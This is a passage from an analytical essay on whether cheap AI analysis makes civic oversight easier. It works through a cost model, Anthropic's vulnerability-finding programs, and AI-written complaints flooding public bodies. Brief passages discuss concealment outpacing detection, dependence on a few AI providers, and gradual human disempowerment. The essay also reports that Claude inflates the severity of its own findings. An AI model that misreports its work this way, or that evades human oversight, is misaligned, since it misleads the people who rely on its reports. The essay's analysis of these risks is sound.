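If concealment improves as fast as analysis, this objection alone is enough to refute the optimists, because the audit is no longer cheap and no resident will buy it. If concealment improves more slowly, the objection only reduces the savings. A city whose AI agents make thousands of small decisions an hour could also become just as hard to follow without anyone intending it.

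**Oversight comes to depend on AI systems and their makers.** This is a serious problem only if most audits run on models from a few AI providers, people can't check the results without another model, and the models are biased or mistaken about the things people most need to know. None of these conditions follows from the others. For example, a city could rely on one provider whose model is accurate, or on ten whose models all make the same mistake.

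Dependence on AI providers would rarely be enough to undermine the optimists' case on road contracts, since a provider has no obvious interest in who resurfaces the high street. It could be enough when the public wants to oversee the providers themselves, or the systems they run for governments. This dependence also creates a new public good, testing the models that produce the audits. The free-rider problem would then move from producing audits to testing models, though it might be smaller there, because one good test of a model serves every city that uses it.

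### Institutions that could use cheap analysis

People between the two camps think cheap analysis will help if somebody builds institutions to use it. A city that refused invoices longer than ten pages would stop the contractor's padding at almost no cost. A council that had to reply in public to every proven overcharge would find overcharges harder to ignore. But an AI model can't impose either rule on a city that doesn't want it.

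In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025), of the Collective Intelligence Project, proposes making personal agents part of how democracy works. She also warns that interactions between AI agents will grow exponentially while the capacity to govern them grows only linearly, so she wants systems that people can audit. To address dependence, Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes legally requiring AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models, so that these companies could adapt them to the interests of different users. Residents could then choose who shaped their delegate, though they would still be choosing among versions of the same few models.

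The people building such tools also have doubts. Existential Hope's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes a workshop that the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute held in Seoul on 5 July 2026 for AI researchers, developers and people who work on democratic institutions. Participants discussed Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses a chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies. The citizen has to confirm the AI's summary before the party receives it, and if enough people support the idea, the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote.

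Team Mirai fits the intermediate view well, because it gives a cheap tool to people who can propose laws. But many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one extending a vaccine to men. The party takes no position on divisive issues. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus, which would be rare in a dispute over who pays back $5 million.

57 participants voted on 33 statements using Pol.is, software that maps where a group agrees and disagrees. They agreed most widely that most of today's AI tools for cooperation would fail against real political incentives. They most strongly rejected the idea that by 2036 people will do better to leave decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

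The vote reflects the views of a small, self-selected group, and Existential Hope gives no percentages. Many participants skipped statements, and together they cast 1,165 of a possible 1,881 votes. Still, developers don't often agree that most tools of the kind they build will fail, although the group also included researchers who study gradual disempowerment. The statement was about tools for cooperation, so it is better evidence about deliberation than about detecting overcharges.

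In an interview at the workshop, Duvenaud said he expects those incentives to put pressure on companies, markets and governments to remove people from their decisions, because a government that answers to its citizens will fall behind one that puts growth first. The interviewer objected that Malthus had also predicted disaster, but fertiliser then let the population multiply. Duvenaud put the odds of things going well at about one in five, a personal estimate with no model behind it that others could check.

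Optimists and sceptics disagree about seven things that evidence could help to settle:

1. How much of the cost of oversight is analysis. If lawyers' fees and council time make up most of the bill, cheaper analysis saves little.
2. Whether enough people have the attention to use what AI finds.
3. Who has the power to act on a finding, and what makes them use it.
4. Whether people with AI tools can go on understanding what AI-run operations do as those operations get faster and more complicated.
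5. Whether concealment gets cheaper as quickly as detection does.
6. How far audits depend on a few AI providers, and how often their models make the same mistakes.
7. Whether citizens can have good reason to trust an audit that they can't check themselves.

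## How much of the cost of oversight is analysis

Free analysis can't save the city more than it now spends on analysis, and finding an overcharge is only part of getting the money back. The cost of one completed act of oversight, from the first suspicion to the repayment, is the sum of its four stages:

C = D + I + L + S

Oversight costs the city D for detection, I for interpretation, L for deliberation and S for sanction. If AI cuts the first two costs by a fraction f, the city saves f × (D + I). Even if AI makes both stages free (f = 1), the city still pays L + S.

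Suppose the city's $50,000 investigation consists of $30,000 for detection and $20,000 for interpretation, and that the council's time then costs $15,000 and the lawyers and courts cost $35,000. If AI cut the cost of detection and interpretation by 99%, the total would fall from $100,000 to $50,500.

| Stage | Human labour only | With AI analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $30,000 | $300 |
| Interpretation | $20,000 | $200 |
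| Deliberation | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Sanction | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $50,500 |

Analysis is now a hundred times cheaper, but the total cost of oversight has only halved. If further progress in AI made analysis another ten times cheaper, it would save only $450. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law in computing, which describes how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

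The answer would change if the costs were split differently. If the city can deduct the overcharge from the contractor's next invoice, imposing the sanction costs almost nothing, and analysis may be most of the total cost. But legal fees may exceed all other costs combined if the contractor appeals twice.

The later stages also affect which overcharges are worth pursuing. A $500 audit that uncovers a $20,000 overcharge doesn't save the city money if recovering it requires spending $50,000 on meetings and lawyers. Leaving deterrence aside, AI lowers the smallest overcharge worth pursuing from $100,000 to $50,500.

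The stages aren't fully independent, which may support the optimists' case. A contractor who sees a clear, well-documented audit may decide to repay without a fight. If that cuts the cost of sanction to $2,000, the total falls to $17,500. But the contractor may instead dispute the AI's reading of the invoices, and then both sides will hire experts and sanction will cost more than before.

### Who pays for the later stages

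Optimists can reply that volunteers never had to pay the whole $100,000, because taxes already fund the council, the courts and the regulators. The free-rider problem applies only to the part that somebody has to supply voluntarily, and that part falls from $50,000 to $500.

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described a similar division of labour in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Critics had accused the US Congress of neglecting its duty to watch federal agencies, because its committees seldom looked for wrongdoing. McCubbins and Schwartz compared such searches, in which Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, to police patrols. They argued that Congress relied mostly on "fire alarms" instead, giving citizens and interest groups ways to examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and stepping in when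 somebody complained.

They thought politicians had good reason to prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers no voter, and it misses whatever falls outside the sample. With alarms, citizens and interest groups supply much of the time and money needed to find violations, while legislators get the credit for fixing them.

Cheap analysis could improve both methods. Olson's theory suggests that alarms will mostly come from those with a lot at stake, such as a trade association, so an agency that overcharges everybody slightly may escape scrutiny. A local newspaper or a public-spirited resident could afford a $500 audit and raise the alarm. The city auditor could also patrol every contract instead of a sample.

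The optimists' reply holds when somebody is already responsible for acting on complaints, can use the evidence as it stands, and has time for another case. Suppose the city has an inspector general who must look into credible complaints. A resident can send the inspector a $500 AI audit and do nothing more. If the inspector can't rely on the AI's work and has to redo it by hand, taxpayers still pay the $20,000 for interpretation. If there is no inspector and the resident has to sue, she faces $35,000 in legal costs to get a $5 refund.

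Even when the reply holds, it only identifies who bears the burden of the later stages. Those stages still take as much work, and a judge who hears the resident's case has less time for other cases.

### What happened when software flaws became cheap to find

Software security is the clearest recent case of cheap detection. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which anyone can read, use and change for free. Repairing a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, is a public good because it benefits everyone who uses the program. The program's maintainers, many of whom are unpaid, do this work.

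The four stages apply fairly well to software. A tool flags suspicious code, and somebody reproduces the flaw and works out how dangerous it is. The maintainers decide whether it matters and how urgent it is, then write and release a patch, which corrects the fault, as a repayment order does in the city. Software has the advantage that maintainers generally want their code to be safe, while the contractor wants to keep the $5 million, so delays in software are more likely to come from a shortage of time than from resistance.

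In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software within a month. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

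The same update tracked the open-source findings that the model rated high or critical severity. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard gives later figures for findings of every severity, so the two columns below describe different sets of bugs.

| Step | High or critical findings, 22 May | All findings, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewers assessed it | 1,752 | 6,376 |
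| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 | 629 |

Reviewers also checked severity in May, and agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 findings they had assessed were high or critical. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without outside review, so the reported findings are not simply a subset of the reviewed ones. Such findings made up 175 of the 530 reports in May and 3,225 of the 5,087 in November.

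The May figures came too early to settle much, because maintainers normally get 90 days to repair a flaw before Anthropic publishes the details, and most of that time remained. A fairer comparison uses findings of every severity on both dates. The Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, as of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, or about 6%. By November the share had doubled to about 12%.

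So time helped, but the number of reports without a known patch still rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, the totals grew by about 91 candidates, 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to patch all the outstanding reports, even if Anthropic sent no new ones, though they will probably decide that some reports don't need a patch.

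Before a candidate reaches a maintainer, outside security firms reproduce the bug, assess its severity and write a report. By November, reviewers had done this for only about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. In the cost model's terms, AI made detection cheap but left much of the interpretation to people. If AI likewise cut the cost of detection in the city by 99% but the cost of interpretation by only half, one completed act of oversight would cost $60,300 instead of $50,500.

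Human review may soon be unnecessary. Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, skips it and sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. Only one was invalid, although 11 duplicated other findings or known issues. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Some include a working exploit, so an engineer can confirm the flaw at once.

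### Companies and volunteers

Companies with paid security teams have fixed many flaws. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, while testing Mythos Preview, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two releases before. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November update, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and credits AI tools for much of the increase in both finding and fixing.

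Yet companies have backlogs too. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. If each patch fixed one flaw, companies and maintainers together had repaired about 7% of the flaws AI had found. The true share is uncertain, because one patch can fix several flaws and the figures come from only 33 organisations.

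Volunteers are less able to catch up. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report bugs more slowly to give them time to design patches. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. In the autumn, the team that coordinates vulnerability reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks. It had published a record number of vulnerabilities that month before it stopped. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching in that field, and that the team wanted to show them that taking a break was fine.

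McCubbins and Schwartz assume that somebody has a duty to respond to an alarm. A volunteer has no such duty and may have a day job. The city uses taxes to pay its judges whether or not a resident complains, but nobody had arranged in advance to pay for the extra repairs that Glasswing made necessary.

A volunteer project can also keep up with serious flaws and still struggle with minor ones. In October the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that billions of devices use, brought a release forward to fix 22 vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, announced this in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). In November OSS Scanner sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, and Stenberg went through the results in a blog post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

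The maintainers accepted five of the scanner's 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. The scanner did well at detection, since 41 reports pointed to a real problem, but only 11% met the maintainers' standard for a vulnerability. They had recently made that standard stricter, which lowered the figure. Deciding whether a real flaw matters is deliberation, and it took the team several days of hard work. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

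### Doubts about the data

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making its models look useful. In June, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data was "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published details of more findings as their disclosure periods ended, so outsiders can now check some of the claims.

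The most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, marked only 217 as fixed in November, while the dashboard showed 629. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Maintainers had patched either 4% or 12% of the reports, depending on which count is right, so most had no patch in either case.

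VulnCheck also argues that repair has almost stopped, because the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. The dashboard doesn't support this. It gained 208 patches over the same period, up from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports for September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's data and concludes that the criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading. It adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products.

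VulnCheck also asks how 94.2% of reviewed findings can be "true positives" when so many are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the term to include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The percentage therefore counts real flaws whether or not anyone needed to hear about them. Anthropic also found that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of each other, and it lowered its totals in November. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of these duplicates.

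Claude also overstates the severity of its findings. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Someone who relied on Claude's ratings would prioritize many minor flaws.

This makes the backlog look worse than it is, because many unpatched flaws are minor. Attackers also ignore most vulnerabilities. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities this year, only about 200, or 0.2%, appear on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck counts 442 entries in the catalogue that credit Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two, or about 0.5%. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the findings are unimpressive. The comparison is rough because the two lists of attacks differ, but Anthropic's findings don't look unusually harmless. A maintainer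 who could identify the few dangerous flaws could leave the rest unpatched with little harm.

### Whether AI-written patches have helped

If AI could also write the repairs, the last stage would get cheaper too, and the cost model would count less against the optimists. This has partly happened. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches, and customers used it to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this went faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. A person still has to review and approve each patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

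curl's experience was less encouraging. Some of the patches that came with its 45 reports were almost exactly what it needed, but more often, Stenberg writes, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the repair. The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. So somebody who knows the code has to check even a patch that looks finished. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the reported bugs were still waiting.

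The additive model also applies within the repair stage. A maintainer has to write the patch, check that it doesn't break anything for existing users, and release it, and then users have to install it. If writing the patch took no effort, the other steps would remain. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a repair, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Anthropic expects repairs to speed up. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). It argues that models now help to write fixes, and that someone else's model will probably find the same flaw soon. But some of the serious flaws it has already reported remain undisclosed after more than 90 days. A shorter deadline gives maintainers a stronger reason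 to hurry, but it doesn't increase the hours they can spend on repairs.

In August Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for using its models, to go to groups that help to secure open-source software, including by patching it. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objected that "credits are not maintainers", since they only help projects that already have people to run the tools. OSS Scanner has the same limitation. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious vulnerabilities, and acknowledges that many can't.

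## Whether people have the attention to use what AI finds

The volunteers who fell behind on AI-reported software flaws knew about the flaws but didn't have time to deal with them. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, described this kind of shortage in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

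Simon also argued that a new computer or department that processes information relieves the rest of an organisation only if it saves people more reading than it creates. A program that reads the city's 200,000 pages of contract files and reports five suspicious contracts easily meets this test. A chatbot that turns a resident's two-paragraph complaint into 20 pages may save her an evening, but it fails the test because an official has to read all 20 pages.

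### Why deliberation costs more than analysis

One audit can serve a million residents, but each resident who wants to understand it has to spend her own time. If all million spend ten minutes on it, the total is about 167,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $3.3 million, about 67 times the cost of the original human investigation and two-thirds of the overcharge.

An AI summary that takes one minute to read would cut the figure to about $330,000. But if the city has 1,000 overcharges a year, as in the earlier example, a resident would need almost 17 hours a year to read all the summaries.

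Societies usually avoid this expense by asking a few people to examine an issue on everyone else's behalf. If the city drew 100 residents by lot and each spent 20 hours on the case, their time would be worth $40,000. It would make sense to spend that much on a $5 million overcharge but not on a $20,000 one.

Some decisions require far more people to pay attention. Tens of thousands of residents have to hear about the audit before they can vote out a council that ignores it. Each resident also has more reason to act if she knows the others have heard, because one informed vote won't change the result on its own.

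### What British institutions have counted

Complaints and information requests are what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire alarms, and AI has made them much easier to write. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that chatbot-written letters were swamping British public bodies. Media Drum World's summary of the report, produced with the help of AI tools, quotes several people who have to read the letters.

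Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long, and that most are now around ten times that length. The longest she knew of was 200 pages. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, said that half the emails her office receives involve AI. Both know the work well, but they were giving impressions rather than counts. Councils recognise AI writing by its length, bullet points and stock phrases, so they probably miss short AI-written complaints and may blame chatbots for some long ones that people wrote themselves.

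The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates information rights, also relied on what officials told it. Its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, published in May, says that staff who handle freedom of information (FOI) requests are seeing more of them. Some requests misquote the law, and others need clarifying before staff can start work. The guidance gives no figures. It doesn't change the law, so authorities have to treat an AI-drafted request like any other.

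The measured counts are less dramatic. Those below come from Media Drum World, the government's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026) and Haines's *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*.

| Body | Count | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Transport for London | 4,769 information requests, 2025–26 | Up 5% on the previous record, two years before |
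| Central government | 20,592 information requests, January–March 2026 | Down 10% in a year |
| Employment tribunals | 14,000 new single claims, April–June 2026 | Up 28% in a year |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | 110,500 complaints, April–September 2026 | Down about 3% in a year |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales | About 3,500 formal complaints, 2024–25 | Up 10% in a year |

Counts of letters may miss most of the extra work, though. Suppose a council received 2,000 complaints a year of two pages each, and now receives 2,100 of 20 pages each. The number of complaints has risen by 5%, but the number of pages has risen from 4,000 to 42,000. At two minutes a page, the reading time has risen from 133 hours to 1,400, which is most of one employee's working year. This example depends on Evans's estimate of length, which a council could easily check by counting the pages in its own files.

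The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, publishes the most detailed figures. In December it forecast 228,600 complaints for the year to March 2027, 15% more than it had budgeted for, and 273,100 for the year after. It named the cost of living and AI among several causes, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*, but did not say how much each contributed to the increase. By September it had already received nearly half the complaints in the first forecast. The second forecast is partly based on the assumption that AI will increase complaints, so it can't be used to prove that AI has that effect.

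Both forecasts are lower than the 2024–25 total of nearly 306,000 complaints (A&O Shearman, *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27*, 2026). Many of those were about commission on car loans, and such cases have since fallen while other complaints have risen. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 53,600 complaints between April and June 2026, down from 68,000 in the same months of 2025, but complaints outside hire purchase, a category that includes many car loans, rose by about 10%.

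Complaints that customers brought themselves, without a claims company, lawyer or relative, rose by 29%, from about 37,200 to 48,100. The rise is consistent with chatbots replacing paid help, but the service had also started to charge professional representatives for bringing cases, which gave them a reason to bring fewer. The service was not obviously overwhelmed, since it closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, up from 46% a year earlier.

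### Agentic flooding

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for the same pattern abroad. They say agentic flooding occurs when AI agents, including ordinary chatbots, cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service.

Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to search 12 countries for services that might be affected, then checked the cases by hand. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 met their criteria, one of which was that an official or a reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI. Officials had blamed AI in 58 cases. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT appeared, so they make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused.

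Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts exceeded 4,000 pages. In almost nine cases out of ten, a chatbot wrote the text and a person did the rest. That share may partly reflect what officials notice, because a rambling legal letter looks more like AI's work than a neatly completed form does. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate and think services are unlikely to collapse.

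### Valid complaints and noise

A surge in complaints could mean that people with real grievances are finally speaking up. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that caseloads at six UK ombudsmen grew by between 16% and 42% in two years. Four of them recently upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints, at least in part. In Scotland, the share upheld rose while the caseload grew by 39%, which would be unlikely if most of the added complaints were baseless.

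But ombudsmen screen complaints before investigating them. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman received more than 123,000 enquiries in 2024–25 and accepted 9,692 complaints. An office short of time that investigated only the strongest cases would also uphold a high share of them.

AI may not be the main cause of the increase in complaints either. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports that complaints about benefits and tax grew by 65%, and those about children's services by 41%. It links the increase to failing services and falling public confidence. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend over three years. None of these bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role. Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial, though he would be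 surprised if AI had no effect.

The German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in one year. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of success had improved. If the chances stayed the same, 55% more people would win money that an official had wrongly refused them. The courts would also have 55% more failed claims to read, so the optimists and the sceptics would both be partly right.

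Complaints to South Africa's National Financial Ombud that once took a paragraph or two can now run to 150 or even 200 pages, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*. Some cite court cases that don't exist, and staff still have to look them up. Reana Steyn, who heads the office, says the firms under complaint also use AI to write their replies. This saves both sides time, but the ombud has to read what they send and insists that people write its own responses.

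Her account is also an impression. The office received nearly 36,000 complaints and resolved 28,000 between March and December 2024, but its published totals don't show how many involved AI. Its figures also show why length is a poor guide to merit. About half of the credit complaints were resolved in the customer's favour in 2024, compared with 12% of those about non-life insurance. An office that left long letters until last could do serious harm to people with credit complaints and much less to those with non-life insurance complaints.

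### Whether informed citizens change outcomes

Citizens can also act on information by voting. James Snyder and David Strömberg tested whether this disciplines politicians in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010). They relied on the fact that American newspaper markets often don't match congressional districts. A paper whose readers mostly live in one district has good reason to cover that district's representative, while a paper whose readers are spread across ten districts covers each representative much less.

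Snyder and Strömberg found that where newspaper markets and congressional districts matched poorly, voters were less likely to be able to name or describe their representative. Those representatives testified at fewer congressional hearings and voted against their party less often, and their districts received less federal money. How well markets and districts match depends mostly on geography, so this is better evidence than comparing keen readers with people who avoid the news. But the researchers didn't assign newspapers at random, and well-matched districts could differ from poorly matched ones in other ways.

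Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Thad Dunning, Guy Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of a programme called Metaketa. Research teams planned seven trials in six countries and completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Shortly before an election, they gave randomly chosen voters information about how politicians had performed and compared them with voters who received none. To prevent selective reporting, the teams agreed on the combined analysis before they saw the data. They found no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted.

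The Brazilian trial came closest to the city's situation. The researchers told voters whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts, and the information made no clear difference to the vote. When the researchers described an imaginary mayor with rejected accounts, people said they would punish him.

An earlier Brazilian study, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), found the opposite. It used a government lottery that chose which towns to audit. Mayors did worse at the next election if auditors had reported corruption before the vote, and the effect was larger in towns with a local radio station.

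The difference may come from how the news arrived. A flyer reaches one household, which can't tell whether anyone else received it. A radio station tells the whole town at once, rivals repeat the story, and the mayor knows that everyone has heard. Newspapers also cover a politician for years, so he may behave better in advance, which a single flyer just before an election can't achieve. The studies took place under very different conditions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

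If it is right, Hall's plan to give every citizen a delegate may do less for elections than the better news articles that Forethought, more modestly, expects AI to produce first. An agent that privately tells each resident about an overcharge works much like the flyers, while a reporter who uses a $500 audit to write a front-page story works more like the radio.

Trials of AI itself have mostly measured what people learn, not whether they act on it. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their colleagues found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the web (Luettgau, Kirk and others, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). That should reassure anyone who feared chatbots would misinform voters, but web search was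 already nearly free and hadn't ended the undersupply of oversight.

Open Council Network already publishes AI summaries of British council meetings. One covers a March 2026 meeting at which the Greater London Authority's audit panel discussed weak safeguarding checks in a programme for young people. A Londoner can now learn this in a minute without sitting through the meeting. Even if many people read such summaries, that wouldn't show that they lead to better checks.

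### What the remedies cost people with a just grievance

The simplest remedy is to pay for more people to read complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service charges a financial firm £680 for each case, so extra complaints bring in extra money. Councils get no extra funding when complaints rise, as Evans points out, so they are more likely to look for ways to receive fewer complaints or read less.

Ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints or the number of attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. A two-page limit stops padding and places little burden on most complainants, since a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as it can lengthen one. But it hurts people with complicated cases, such as a family describing six years of poor social care. A limit on attachments could also keep out the documents that prove the case. An office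 could avoid much of this harm by accepting a short summary first and asking for the documents later. However, a length limit does not reduce the number of complaints.

**Fees.** Since April 2026 the ombudsman has charged professional representatives £80 for a case the customer wins and £260 for one the firm wins. Customers who bring their own complaints pay nothing. An earlier round of charges seems to have discouraged weak cases. Representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints in 2024–25, but just under a fifth between April and December 2025, according to The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’*.

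Representatives will also drop some good cases. A representative with a 30% chance of winning pays an average fee of 0.3 × £80 + 0.7 × £260 = £206. If it keeps a quarter of any award, it will on average lose money on claims below about £2,750, even when the customer is right. Customers can still complain for free, perhaps with a chatbot's help, so the fee does less harm than it would have five years ago.

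A flat fee for information requests would do more damage to collective oversight. The Australian government has considered bringing one back after a wave of AI-written requests. A resident with only $5 at stake won't pay $30 to see the city's contract records, so the fee would bring back the free-rider problem that cheap analysis was supposed to remove. Schmitz and colleagues add that fees and compulsory in-person appointments mostly deter poor and vulnerable people.

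**AI triage.** Institutions can also use AI to sort and summarise what they receive. In 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, usually for a single step, such as summarising opinions in public comments. This passes Simon's test if staff can rely on the summary, but the summary adds to their work if they have to read the original as well.

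Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints, of which 300 are justified, and its AI system wrongly rejects 5% of the justified ones. Fifteen people lose a case they should have won, and they may never learn that nobody read their complaint. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. A University of Warwick project examined whether AI tools at councils' first point of contact in the West Midlands could lead to discrimination. It is safer to use AI to set the order in which staff read complaints, and to have people check a random sample of those ranked lowest.

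Rejecting everything that looks AI-written would be worse. Rosenbaum notes that American experience suggests chatbots particularly help people who are less proficient in English. These people often had the most trouble complaining before.

**Pooled complaints.** mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) proposes making one person's effort serve others. The charity runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes information requests and their answers, so that the next person with the same question can look up the reply. Some requests could be avoided this way. In 2023–24 Transport for London answered almost 400 requests, roughly one in eleven, by pointing to earlier replies or to other information that it had published or was about to publish (TfL, 2024).

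Car loans are a much larger example. Britain's financial regulator paused the handling of complaints about car loan commission and announced plans for a single compensation scheme. Commission complaints to the ombudsman fell from 14,400 in the last three months of 2024 to about 400 in the same months of 2025. A triage system is unlikely to save that much reading. But people already in the queue had to wait while others argued over the law, and in mid-2026 the ombudsman still couldn't move many of their cases forward. A single scheme can also treat somebody with unusual losses as an average case.

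Pooling works less well when people use volume to show strength of feeling. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes how supporters of a go-kart track in Sydney used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record was 800. The submissions total 345,000 words, or about 94 each. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them all in 23 hours, not the 45 days the track's operator boasted it would take staff, though recording and answering them would take longer.

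RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new democratic institutions, recommends software that groups similar submissions and looks for views that win support from people who usually disagree. Ten thousand copies of one letter would then count as one view. That is a sensible defence against organised campaigns, but it would be a bad way to handle complaints, because someone who is the only person an official has cheated may have no supporters.

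### How to tell whether AI has relieved the shortage

The Financial Ombudsman Service aims to resolve 290,000 cases in 2027–28, helped partly by AI. Of these, 240,000 would be unrelated to car loan commission, which it says would be a record outside years of mass claims. But since October, new rules have let it dismiss more cases as unsuitable, so it could hit the target without giving more people a proper hearing.

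A better measure is the number of justified complaints that an office puts right per hour of staff time. An ombudsman could test AI's effect on this by randomly assigning incoming complaints to teams with and without AI tools. Experienced staff who didn't know which team had handled a case would then review a sample, including rejected complaints. If the AI-assisted teams put right twice as many justified complaints per hour and wrongly rejected no more of them, AI would have relieved the shortage in that office. If they only closed cases faster, they might just be rejecting more complaints.

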